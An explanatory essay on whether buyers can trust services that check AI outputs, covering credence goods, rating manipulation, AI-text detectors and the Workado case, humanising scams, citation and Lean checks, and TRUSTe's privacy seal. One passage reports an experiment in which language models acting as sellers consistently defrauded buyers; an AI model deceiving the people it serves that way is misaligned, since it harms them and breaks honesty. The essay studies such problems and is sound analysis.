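# Who verifies the verifiers: trust, reputation and gaming in third-party services that check AI outputs

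## Why buyers of checks cannot judge what they buy

A checking service, or checker, is a person, company or program that gives a verdict on an AI output and is independent of both the AI system's maker and its user. The verdict may be a single word, such as "correct", "wrong" or "written by AI", or a short report with reasons. A citation checker checks whether the court cases in an AI-drafted brief exist and support the argument. A code reviewer reads an AI-written program for bugs and security holes. A fact-checker compares the claims in an AI-written article with records and other reporting. An AI-text detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote an essay.

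People need services that check AI outputs because they now take advice from AI systems on matters they cannot judge themselves. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, describes the wide use of language models for medical, financial and legal advice, and points to court cases, including Harber v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (2023), in which people relied on AI-generated material, sometimes to their detriment. The people who most need a checker are those who cannot easily tell a real precedent from an invented one, so they have to decide whether to trust the checker without being able to judge its work.

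### Credence goods

For half a century, economists have studied buyers who cannot judge what they buy, mostly in car repair and medicine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. The term extended an older classification that separated goods buyers can inspect before paying, such as clothes, from goods whose quality they learn by consuming them, such as wine.

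The term "credence good" has since acquired two senses, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) separate in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, the buyer can see whether the problem has gone away but not whether the treatment was the right one. A car owner, for example, knows that the car starts again but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. In the second, quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, as with organic food or tuna that fishermen claim to have caught without harming dolphins. Checks on AI outputs mostly fit the second sense, because a user who pays for the verdict "correct" has the same document before and after, with no repair to observe.

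Sellers of credence goods can cheat by doing too little, by doing too much, or by charging for work they never did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) open *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part shows that the mechanic replaced something, and an owner who can inspect it may also learn whether it was broken. A customer who is billed for a careful review has no similar way to tell whether the checker only ran a spelling check, unless the customer can follow a record of the work.

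Studies of surgery and taxi rides have found evidence of this kind of cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor, or a member of a doctor's family, to undergo one of seven major operations. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) cites a field experiment in Athens where taxi drivers took passengers who did not know the best route on significantly longer detours. The paper also presents a mathematical model in which two repair shops compete for customers and no equilibrium is free of fraud. However, the model assumes away reputation, which most buyers of checks would hope to rely on.

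Dulleck and colleagues tested that hope in an experiment with 936 participants. They varied four conditions independently: whether sellers had to supply a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem (liability), whether buyers could see which treatment they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether sellers competed. Liability made a crucial difference to how well the market worked. Recognising past sellers made little difference, and competition lowered prices without improving efficiency as long as sellers were free to supply inadequate treatment. Reputation here meant only a buyer's own past dealings, so the result does not show that public ratings fail, but it suggests that buyers learn slowly from their own experience of such goods. Liability is also harder to arrange for checkers than for mechanics, because somebody must first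 show that a verdict was wrong.

Many checkers are themselves language models, which gives a further experiment by Erlei some bearing, although the models in it sold treatments and not verdicts. Each buyer has a big or a small problem with equal probability and earns 10 if the seller solves it. A cheap treatment solves only small problems; an expensive one solves both. If nothing restrains sellers, theory expects them always to supply the cheap treatment and charge their higher price, p. The buyer's expected gain is then

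½(10 − p) − ½p = 5 − p.

Buyers who stay out of the market earn 1.6, so with whole-number prices they enter only if p is 3 or less. Theory therefore predicts a market that survives at a low price but fails every buyer with a big problem. When language models played both sides without liability, no transaction succeeded, because the sellers priced aggressively and consistently chose to defraud, and the buyers stayed away. Human pairs did better than theory predicts. Markets also worked well when human sellers could set a model's objective and buyers could see it, but the gains disappeared when the objective was hidden.

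### A bogus checker and a real one

A customer may have little evidence for judging a checker. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 AI outputs, 50 are wrong. A bogus checker passes all 1,000 without examining them. A real checker catches 40 of the 50 errors and wrongly flags 19 good outputs.

| | Bogus checker | Real checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs passed | 50 | 10 |
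| Good outputs wrongly flagged | 0 | 19 |
| Good outputs passed | 950 | 931 |
| Right verdicts | 950 (95.0%) | 971 (97.1%) |

The bogus checker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy. Customers could identify it by the share of errors it catches, which is 0%, compared with 80% for the genuine checker. But to work out that share, they need the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, for a fair number of wrong outputs, and they buy checks because they don't have it.

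Suppose a customer eventually learns the truth about 20 randomly chosen outputs. The bogus checker has about a 36% chance of being right on all 20, and the real one has about a 56% chance. A customer who compared only the checkers' accuracy, using a separate sample for each, would need to know the truth about roughly 1,350 outputs per checker to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

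The comparison becomes more misleading as AI systems improve. Suppose the real checker still catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, but the share of wrong outputs falls from 5% to 1%. The bogus checker is now right 99.0% of the time and the real one 97.8%. The two are equally accurate when about 2.4% of outputs are wrong, and below that rate a ranking by accuracy puts the bogus checker first.

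Customers may also prefer the bogus checker, which is fast and cheap and never reports a problem. The real one issues 59 warnings, each of which takes somebody time to deal with, and about a third of them are mistaken. False alarms tend to come to light quickly, as when a developer finds that the flagged code works, while a missed error may surface months later or never. If customers complain about all 19 false alarms but discover only one missed error in ten, the real checker collects 20 complaints and the bogus one 5. Confirmed catches would win customers back to the real checker, but customers can confirm a catch only if they can see that the flagged output was wrong. A reader who knows no Portuguese can judge neither a Portuguese translation nor a warning about it.

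### Ratings and the ways to game them

Customers who each learn the truth only now and then might together learn enough to judge a checker. A rater is anyone who scores a checker or another rater, and a reputation system is a rule that turns many raters' scores into one public measure of trust, such as an average number of stars. Some evidence suggests that pooling scores helps with credence goods. Erlei cites a 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but giving consumers a chance to diagnose the problem themselves did not. Pooling works only if the raters know something about quality and are who they appear to be. Honest raters' scores can mislead, as the complaints in the worked example show, and dishonest raters have at least three ways to distort the results.

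In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates false identities to pose as many raters or checkers. Suppose 20 real customers have given a checker an average of 2 stars out of 5. If its owner opens 180 fake accounts and gives 5 stars from each, the average rises to 4.7.

In *collusion*, parties that really are separate agree to rate one another highly or to confirm one another's verdicts. Two code-review firms, for example, might agree to confirm each other's verdicts whenever a customer of one asks the other for a second opinion. Checking identities does not help, because both firms are real.

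*Whitewashing* means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. For example, a citation checker whose rating has fallen to 1.8 stars because it missed too many invented cases could close its account and return the following week under another name, with no rating. Customers can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer, but this also shuts out honest ones.

A seal or badge replaces the crowd of raters with one certifying body. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which buyers cannot tell good AI systems from "lemons", the economists' word for bad goods that look like good ones. In the simulation, even a simple badge can reduce harmful purchases if the low-accuracy label reliably marks the lemons. The researchers can stipulate that the label is reliable, but buyers in a real market have to trust whoever awards it.

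### The regress

The difficulty now repeats itself one level up:

1. A user cannot tell whether an AI output is right, and so asks a checker.
2. The user cannot tell whether the checker is competent and honest, and so looks at its rating or its seal.
3. The rating comes from raters and the seal from a certifying body. The user cannot judge these either, and so looks for someone who scores the raters or supervises the certifier.
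4. That supervisor is one more stranger whose verdicts the user cannot check, and step 3 begins again.

Whoever vouches for a checker needs someone to vouch for them, which creates a regress. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) face this problem in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, where they propose outside audits of AI developers. They write that auditing can contribute to trust only "if auditors themselves are trusted" and if failing an audit has real consequences. They look to reputation, government and civil society to keep auditors honest, but someone has to trust each of these too. Extra levels may still be worth having, since a cheat might have to corrupt several bodies instead of one. But a system with any number of levels still needs an arbiter, a person, body or procedure whose decision people accept without a further check.

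### What a novice can go by

Philosophers call this difficulty the novice/expert problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates already asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Most later work starts from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which considers a novice who faces two rival experts and doesn't know enough about their subject to decide between them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still justify trusting one of them more: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

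Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot judge the premises. The novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman considers a real though inconclusive sign of expertise. Quick and polished delivery is a much weaker sign, since people can learn it without learning the subject. Fluent reasons from a language model also call for caution, because it can produce them as readily for a bad verdict as for a good one.

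On the agreement of others Goldman has an exact result, and it bears directly on ratings. Let H be the claim that a certain checker is good, and suppose that raters X and Y both endorse it. The strength of their joint evidence is a likelihood ratio, which tells how much more probable the two endorsements are if H is true than if it is false:

[P(X endorses | H) / P(X endorses | not H)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, H) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, not H)]

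Suppose X endorses 80% of good checkers and 20% of bad ones. The first factor is then 4, and a novice who began with even odds should be 80% confident in H. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently, the second factor is also 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to about 94%. If Y merely copies X, the second factor is 1 and confidence stays at 80%, however many more copyists follow. The same is true if Y only sometimes follows X, as long as Y is as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. The 180 invented accounts in the Sybil example provide no evidence at all, because their owner would have given the checker 5 stars whatever its quality. Some philosophers dispute Goldman's wider doubts about relying on the number of people who agree, but a reputation system that adds up scores without accounting for how raters arrived at them will count copied and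 invented ratings as independent evidence.

Evidence of a checker's interests is often the easiest to obtain, because a novice can ask who pays the checker without understanding its method. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Credentials depend on the judgement of whoever confers them, so a novice who relies on them faces the same problem again in deciding whether to trust that judgement.

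That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best source of all. He argues that novices can score some past answers even though they lack the expertise to produce them, because a statement can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and within it later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. If an expert is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can conclude that the expert has some special competence without sharing it. Those experts can then vouch for others, so a chain of trust could end in results that anybody can see.

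Goldman admits that novices only occasionally have such records; a juror cannot collect them on two expert witnesses. Even complete records may not be enough. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model of a community whose members see everyone's record perfectly. Under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by past success lowered the community's overall accuracy and kept it from identifying the real experts.

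### Where only experts can recognise experts

Goldman's solution works only if outsiders can eventually see the results, which may never happen in some fields. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if the average adult can use some test to tell whether it succeeds. Passengers can see that planes rarely crash, so they can trust aeronautical engineering as a whole and the licences the profession grants. A field without such a test is subtle. Outsiders can still assess some subtle fields through a related obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, for instance, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such connection a cognitive island. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples.

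Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it takes expertise to recognise the experts in it. Complete novices are helpless there, but Nguyen argues that people with some competence can still benefit from expert advice, because they can recognise others who have more. For instance, a friend may keep producing arguments that they come to accept as better than their own. The danger is that they rely on their own judgement to choose advisers. If that judgement is badly off, they will choose bad advisers, who will confirm their errors, and this can happen without laziness or malice. Nguyen also concludes that no island can have a "public license", a way of certifying experts that all sides accept, because people who disagree about the subject will disagree about who is good at it.

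Some checks are easier for outsiders to judge than others. Anyone with access to a law library can confirm that a cited case exists, and so can test a citation checker's record on that point. Judging whether the case supports the argument takes some legal training. If a checker rates the fairness of an AI-written summary of a political dispute, its approval would probably carry weight with only one side.

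Evaluating whole AI systems is a young business related to checking single outputs, and its clients already have trouble judging what they buy. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* is an essay that argues for building up this profession. In it, Shea Brown, who heads the assurance firm BABL AI, says of clients: "They can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work." Large companies therefore call one of a handful of well-known names. Brown would begin with accreditation, in which a higher body formally recognises that a checker is competent and independent. That body might well know more than the clients do, but they would have to trust it too.

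Every scheme for choosing checkers relies on a chain of trust that ends somewhere. With the star ratings above, it ends at 200 accounts, which an owner can corrupt in an afternoon. An accreditor may be harder to corrupt, and a result that anyone can see may be harder still. So it makes sense to ask of any scheme where the chain ends and how hard that point is to corrupt.

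## Detectors of AI-written text: accuracy claims customers could not test

Schools, publishers and scientific journals use AI-text detectors to screen submissions. Most detectors compute a score and label the text "AI" when the score passes a threshold. They can miss AI writing or flag human writing as AI (a false positive), which may lead to an unjust accusation of cheating. Sellers tend to advertise a single accuracy figure, and in 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case about one such figure.

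### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, had a detector on its website by November 2022. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate and said it was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model inside Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, yet Workado advertised that its detector also recognised text from Claude and Bard. The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic writing. Workado did not run its own test on the marketing copy and other plain prose that its customers typically submitted.

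The students had also tested the model on non-academic writing and posted the results online. Its best overall accuracy there was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written texts. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. The comparison was a little unfair, although the model did miss nearly half of the AI-written texts that customers were paying it to find. If half the test texts were human-written and both figures come from the same run, the model passed about 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would have flagged half of them.

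The students' results were available to customers, but finding them required knowing which model the detector used, and none of the advertising quoted in the complaint names the model.

The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and the company already holds competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must keep its test data and any records of how it kept training texts out of the tests and why the test texts suit the expected use. It had 180 days to email its subscribers about the settlement, and it must file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. It imposes no fine for the original advertising, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

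Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to outside testing. The FTC declined, replying that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct and that Workado's evidence could include independent tests. It also declined the Center for AI and Digital Policy's request that Workado publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The email to subscribers says that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim, but it gives no replacement figure, leaving out both the 74.5% and the 53.2%.

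### Detectors that sell the cure

Workado's subscription also included suggested rewrites of flagged sentences, and the company promised in an April 2024 advertisement to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". Other companies now specialise in such rewriting, which they call "humanising".

In March 2026 the news agency AFP reported on three detectors, JustDone, TextGuard and Refinely, that appeared to exist mainly to sell the removal of AI traces from text. AFP's investigation, which The Star carried as *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam*, tested them on human-written texts in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English. The detectors flagged all of the texts as having high AI content, including passages from a Hungarian classic of 1916. They also flagged nonsense. JustDone rated a human-written report on the war between the United States and Iran as 88% AI, then offered to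 remove the traces of AI and charged up to $9.99 for the "100% unique text".

JustDone and Refinely also seemed to work without an internet connection, which AFP took as a sign that the results might be scripted. This is weak evidence on its own, because a small detection model can run inside a web page. Stronger evidence is that the three tools flagged every text the reporters submitted as AI-written. Debora Weber-Wulff, an academic in Germany who has studied detection tools, called the three tools scams to sell a humanising tool that often returns garbled jargon.

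TextGuard's support team replied that its results "are considered accurate within our technology" and that it could not compare them with those of other systems. JustDone said that no detector can guarantee perfect accuracy and that its free version uses a lighter model, which may be less precise. AFP also put its findings to Refinely but reports no answer.

A detector's seller might flag every text as AI-written because this can sell more rewrites. Suppose 1,000 people each paste in a text, AI wrote 200 of the texts, and 5% of the people who see the verdict "AI" pay $9.99 for a rewrite. The seller would earn about $100 from 10 rewrites with an accurate detector, and about $500 from 50 rewrites with one that always answers "AI", which needs no detection model.

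Writers can be fooled in this way even though they know whether they wrote their own text, because many are trying to predict what a university's or a client's detector will conclude and cannot see that in advance. A student who wrote every word may still pay $9.99 for a rewrite to be safe. The seller can then show a low AI score for the rewritten text, but the student cannot tell whether the rewrite was necessary or whether it worked. Unneeded treatment is a known risk with credence goods, and here the seller also controls the test used to show that the treatment worked.

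False verdicts of this kind also hurt people who never used the detector. AFP found that pro-government influencers in Hungary circulated JustDone screenshots to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an opposition campaign document.

### What independent tests found

A customer can catch a detector that always answers "AI" by pasting in a page from an old novel, but telling a good detector from a mediocre one takes far more text. If a customer submits 20 old essays and the detector flags none as AI, the customer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a false-positive rate above about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 essays with none flagged.

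Researchers have run larger tests and establish ground truth in much the same way, by taking human writing from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and having language models produce the AI texts. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four models each write a matching set. University of Chicago centres and a Google Cloud research programme supported the work, and Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used 495 human passages by 99 authors and two sets of 297 AI passages in its 2026 test. The models wrote one set from only a short prompt, while for the other they were given five passages by a human author and told to imitate the style. Epoch AI named no funder in its write-up.

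The 2025 results in the table come from Jabarian and Imas, who used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four models. The 2026 results come from Epoch AI, which used each detector's default setting.

| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | Plain AI text missed, 2026 | Imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
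| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The RoBERTa detector misses almost no AI text because it flags nearly everything, much like the tools that AFP investigated. The commercial detectors in the table are far better, and other studies support the finding that the best of them rarely flag human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and by 2025 it flagged at least one essay from more than half of the applicants. GPTZero provided free access for the study, but it had no control over the essay dates, which place the earlier essays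 before ChatGPT's release.

How much AI text the detectors miss is much less certain, because it depends on who or what is trying to evade them. When Jabarian and Imas passed their AI texts through a humaniser called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a different humaniser, Undetectable AI, on rewritten research abstracts, and both detectors missed at least 96% of the resulting texts. A buyer who relied on the first study might therefore have overestimated Pangram's ability to withstand humanisers. Pangram had supplied its software for the second study, which suggests that giving researchers free access does not always lead to a favourable result.

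A new language model can have the same effect even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent Meta model. The same version of Pangram had caught all of Epoch AI's plain AI texts. The researchers also trained their own detectors, and one trained on Meta's earlier models caught just 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. They conclude that users should recheck a detector's accuracy with every new model. Such checks can also go out of date quickly. On 30 September 2026, soon after the researchers finished, Pangram retired the version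 they had tested.

A detector may correctly identify AI use without showing whether it broke the customer's rules. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of abstracts from 2013–15, and GPTZero flagged 38%. A language model had edited these texts, so the flags are errors only if the customer's rules allow AI editing. A university that allows such editing but treats a flag as proof of cheating would punish students who had followed its rules.

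The leading detectors also give conflicting results on real texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two of them on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI and half as human. GPTZero labelled 118 of the articles differently, including 108 that Pangram had labelled as AI and GPTZero labelled as human. An editor who pays for both detectors would have no ground truth to show which was right.

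### How buyers choose a detector

The choice of detector can have serious consequences. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen one track of submissions and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without review. That implies about 970 submissions. If people had written all of them, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 5,000 would probably have flagged none, while one with the 3.8% rate that Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai would have flagged nearly 40.

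Few buyers seem to have such figures when they choose a detector. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, Jabarian describes the situation before the study as one in which "everyone is claiming to be the best in town". Searches for the best detector lead to rankings by parties with something to sell. Spero's *Which AI Detector Is Most Accurate?* (2026), published on Pangram's own website, lists 30 detectors and puts Pangram first. Pangram also does well in independent tests, but readers cannot tell that from the list.

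Other rankings contradict one another. Working Educators' *Best AI Detector 2026* (2026) gives 92% accuracy to Turnitin, best known for its plagiarism software, and ranks Proofademic.ai first with 99.8%. Free AI Humanizer's *AI Detector Comparison 2026* (2026) gives Turnitin 84% and ranks Originality.ai first. It also reports that GPTZero wrongly flagged 12% of human texts in June 2026, while the version Epoch AI tested that month flagged none of 495. The choice of texts may explain some of the gap, but a site that promotes a humaniser benefits when its readers fear false flags. Some rankings also carry referral links to the detectors they recommend, which can earn the publisher a commission. Working Educators advertises that it has none, but readers have to take its word for this.

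Many institutions may not compare detectors. Working Educators, a ranking site, says that most colleges use Turnitin because its detector comes with the plagiarism licence they already pay for and runs inside their teaching software. The site's account is not a survey, but it would explain how a detector could spread without being shown to be more accurate than its rivals. Sellers can also reassure buyers by naming prestigious customers, and they can invent those customers. Two of the detectors AFP investigated were advertised as having users from institutions such as Cornell University, which told AFP that it had no established relations with any detector company.

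Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, told the Reuters Institute that detector companies' business depends on large institutions using detectors for important decisions, which he considers the worst use for them. He thinks Pangram, which advertises 99.98% accuracy, is probably solid for estimating how much AI text a large collection contains. But when he created 588 AI-written samples to target weaknesses he had already noticed, such as rhyme and archaic language, Pangram labeled 86% of them human.

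Some services now use detectors to certify that work is human-made. ProudlyHuman, co-founded by Alan Finkel, Australia's former chief scientist, sells such certificates. For texts, it combines the scores of several detectors and refuses the certificate above a certain threshold, with a human reviewer for less clear cases. Readers can report a certificate they doubt, and Finkel told the Reuters Institute that such complaints are really the only way the company would learn that somebody had gamed the system. Readers who trust the seal are relying on the detectors behind it, but the seal does not show their names or error rates.

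### Verdicts that anyone can repeat

GPTZero also sells a tool that looks for invented references, and its verdicts are much easier to check. In 2026 the company used it on publications by large consulting firms. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines four reports by PwC Middle East and lists the references that the company judged fake, with reasons. One report cites an article on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh as appearing in volume 24 of the *Journal of Transport & Health*. The article is not in that volume, which anyone can check.

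The company gives a second kind of verdict on another of the reports, an 84% chance that AI wrote all of it, or 100% without the references and other end matter. Readers have little way to check this number, because running the same detector again would only repeat the result, and there is no record they can consult to see who wrote the report.

GPTZero says its investigations have proved that both its AI detector and its citation tool are accurate. The fake references are evidence that the citation tool works, but only indirect evidence for the detector, since people can invent or garble references too. The company has an obvious interest in the findings and ends the article by inviting readers to try its product. This matters less for the references, because readers can look them up without trusting the company. The *Financial Times* verified the research, according to International Accounting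 Bulletin, and EY and KPMG withdrew reports after earlier GPTZero investigations. PwC Middle East said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*.

Looking up references also has limits. GPTZero called only four references in the PwC reports fake and left others as "unsure", because consultants often cite so briefly that nobody can tell which source they meant. In a KPMG report with 45 references, GPTZero found that 5 cited real sources accurately, 28 garbled the details of a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to settle. A reader who looks up only the flagged references can learn whether the tool raises false alarms, but has to look up the rest to learn how many fakes it missed.

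Proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, allow a more complete check. The author writes the statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the rules and the stated axioms. Anyone can download the file and rerun the check, so it doesn't matter whether a professor, a stranger or an AI system wrote the proof. The person running it should also check that the author has not left a gap marked for later or added a convenient axiom, and Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. After that, the person mostly has to trust the kernel, which many people have examined and which gives every user the same answer.

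The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the customer intended. Suppose a shop wants proof that its software never charges a negative price, and an AI system states the claim using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean accepts the proof, but its subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so a discount of 15 on a price of 10 gives 0, and the statement is true for any discount. If the shop's software uses ordinary integers, it can still charge −5. Someone who understands both the shop's needs and Lean's conventions has to read the statement to catch the mistake.

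## Auditors paid by those they audit: TRUSTe and the Gujarat experiment

Anyone can rerun a Lean proof, so it hardly matters who paid for it. Most other checks are harder to repeat, so it matters a good deal who hires the checker. Often the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector, and it wants a good result. Researchers have measured the effects of this arrangement in two markets outside AI: privacy seals for websites and pollution audits of factories. In both cases, independent tests of the websites or chimneys gave the researchers the ground truth that buyers of checks usually lack.

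### TRUSTe's privacy seal

For up to $7,999 a year, TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show on their registration and checkout pages as a sign that they handled personal data properly. Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private certification as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. It cited TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine, which was linked to the Better Business Bureau, a network of local organisations that handle complaints about businesses.

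In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with these seals were safer. He took a list of about 529,000 popular websites from a large American internet provider and looked up each site's rating from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with automated systems. One system entered a new email address into every form it found and counted the messages that followed. Another installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other systems looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

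| Group of sites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy, according to SiteAdvisor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman ran regressions that controlled for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org. Because TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a simple page of text can, he also compared only sites with forms or downloads. The estimated gap was then about half as large as in the plain comparison but still statistically significant, so complexity may account for part of it. Untrustworthy sites were more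 likely to have a seal, but this doesn't mean that the seal made them worse.

BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe, but the evidence is thin. If its members had been no safer than other sites, about 7 of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce 3 or fewer about 7% of the time. The regressions showed no statistically significant benefit, and among complex sites the estimate suggested that members were less safe, though that was not significant either. BBBOnLine examined its applicants more closely than TRUSTe did. A site had to belong to a local BBB chapter, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. These checks took time, and applicants faced a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote his draft, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

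### Why a lax seal attracts the sites that most need one

Economists call this pattern adverse selection. It arises when people know something about themselves that the other side of a deal does not, and the people the other side would rather avoid are more likely to accept. For instance, people who expect to live unusually long are more likely to buy an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life.

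The same thing can happen with certification, as a hypothetical seal that costs $3,000 a year shows. A famous shop would gain only $1,000 from the seal, because its customers already trust it, so it does not apply. An honest but unknown shop would gain $4,000 and does apply. A third site makes $15,000 a year by selling its visitors' email addresses, and would gain $10,000 from a seal that reassured them. If the certifier investigates and requires the site to stop the sales, the site would lose more than it gained, so it does not apply. If the certifier only asks the site to describe its own practices, the site can keep selling addresses, pays the same $3,000 as the honest shop, and has more to gain from the seal than either of the others.

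The certifier has a reason to be lax because it earns a fee for each seal it grants and nothing for rejecting an applicant. According to Edelman, TRUSTe relied mainly on members' self-descriptions and users' complaints. He cites a report of only two revoked certifications in ten years. TRUSTe's own records listed 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Some of its rules repeated existing obligations, such as the federal requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

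Edelman judges the seal by the same comparison as Goldman's formula for endorsements. The seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones had TRUSTe's seal, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who knew these figures would have been 97.5% confident that a typical site on the list was trustworthy, but only 94.6% confident after noticing the seal.

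If visitors knew this, they would ignore the seal, and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because some visitors learn slowly or never learn. A certifier that starts with respectable members earns a good reputation, and later members can profit from it until visitors notice. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites rated untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so.

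### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed in the paper and in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a post on his website. SiteAdvisor was a commercial company offering another way to judge websites, so he may have had an interest in making seals look bad. But its systems tested sites with and without seals in the same way, and readers could repeat some of the tests. One TRUSTe member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers. A single email address entered there received 485 messages a week.

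TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study soon after Edelman published his draft. TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. It mainly objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe certified that a site told visitors what it did with their data and gave them a choice. A site could meet that standard and still send hundreds of emails a week.

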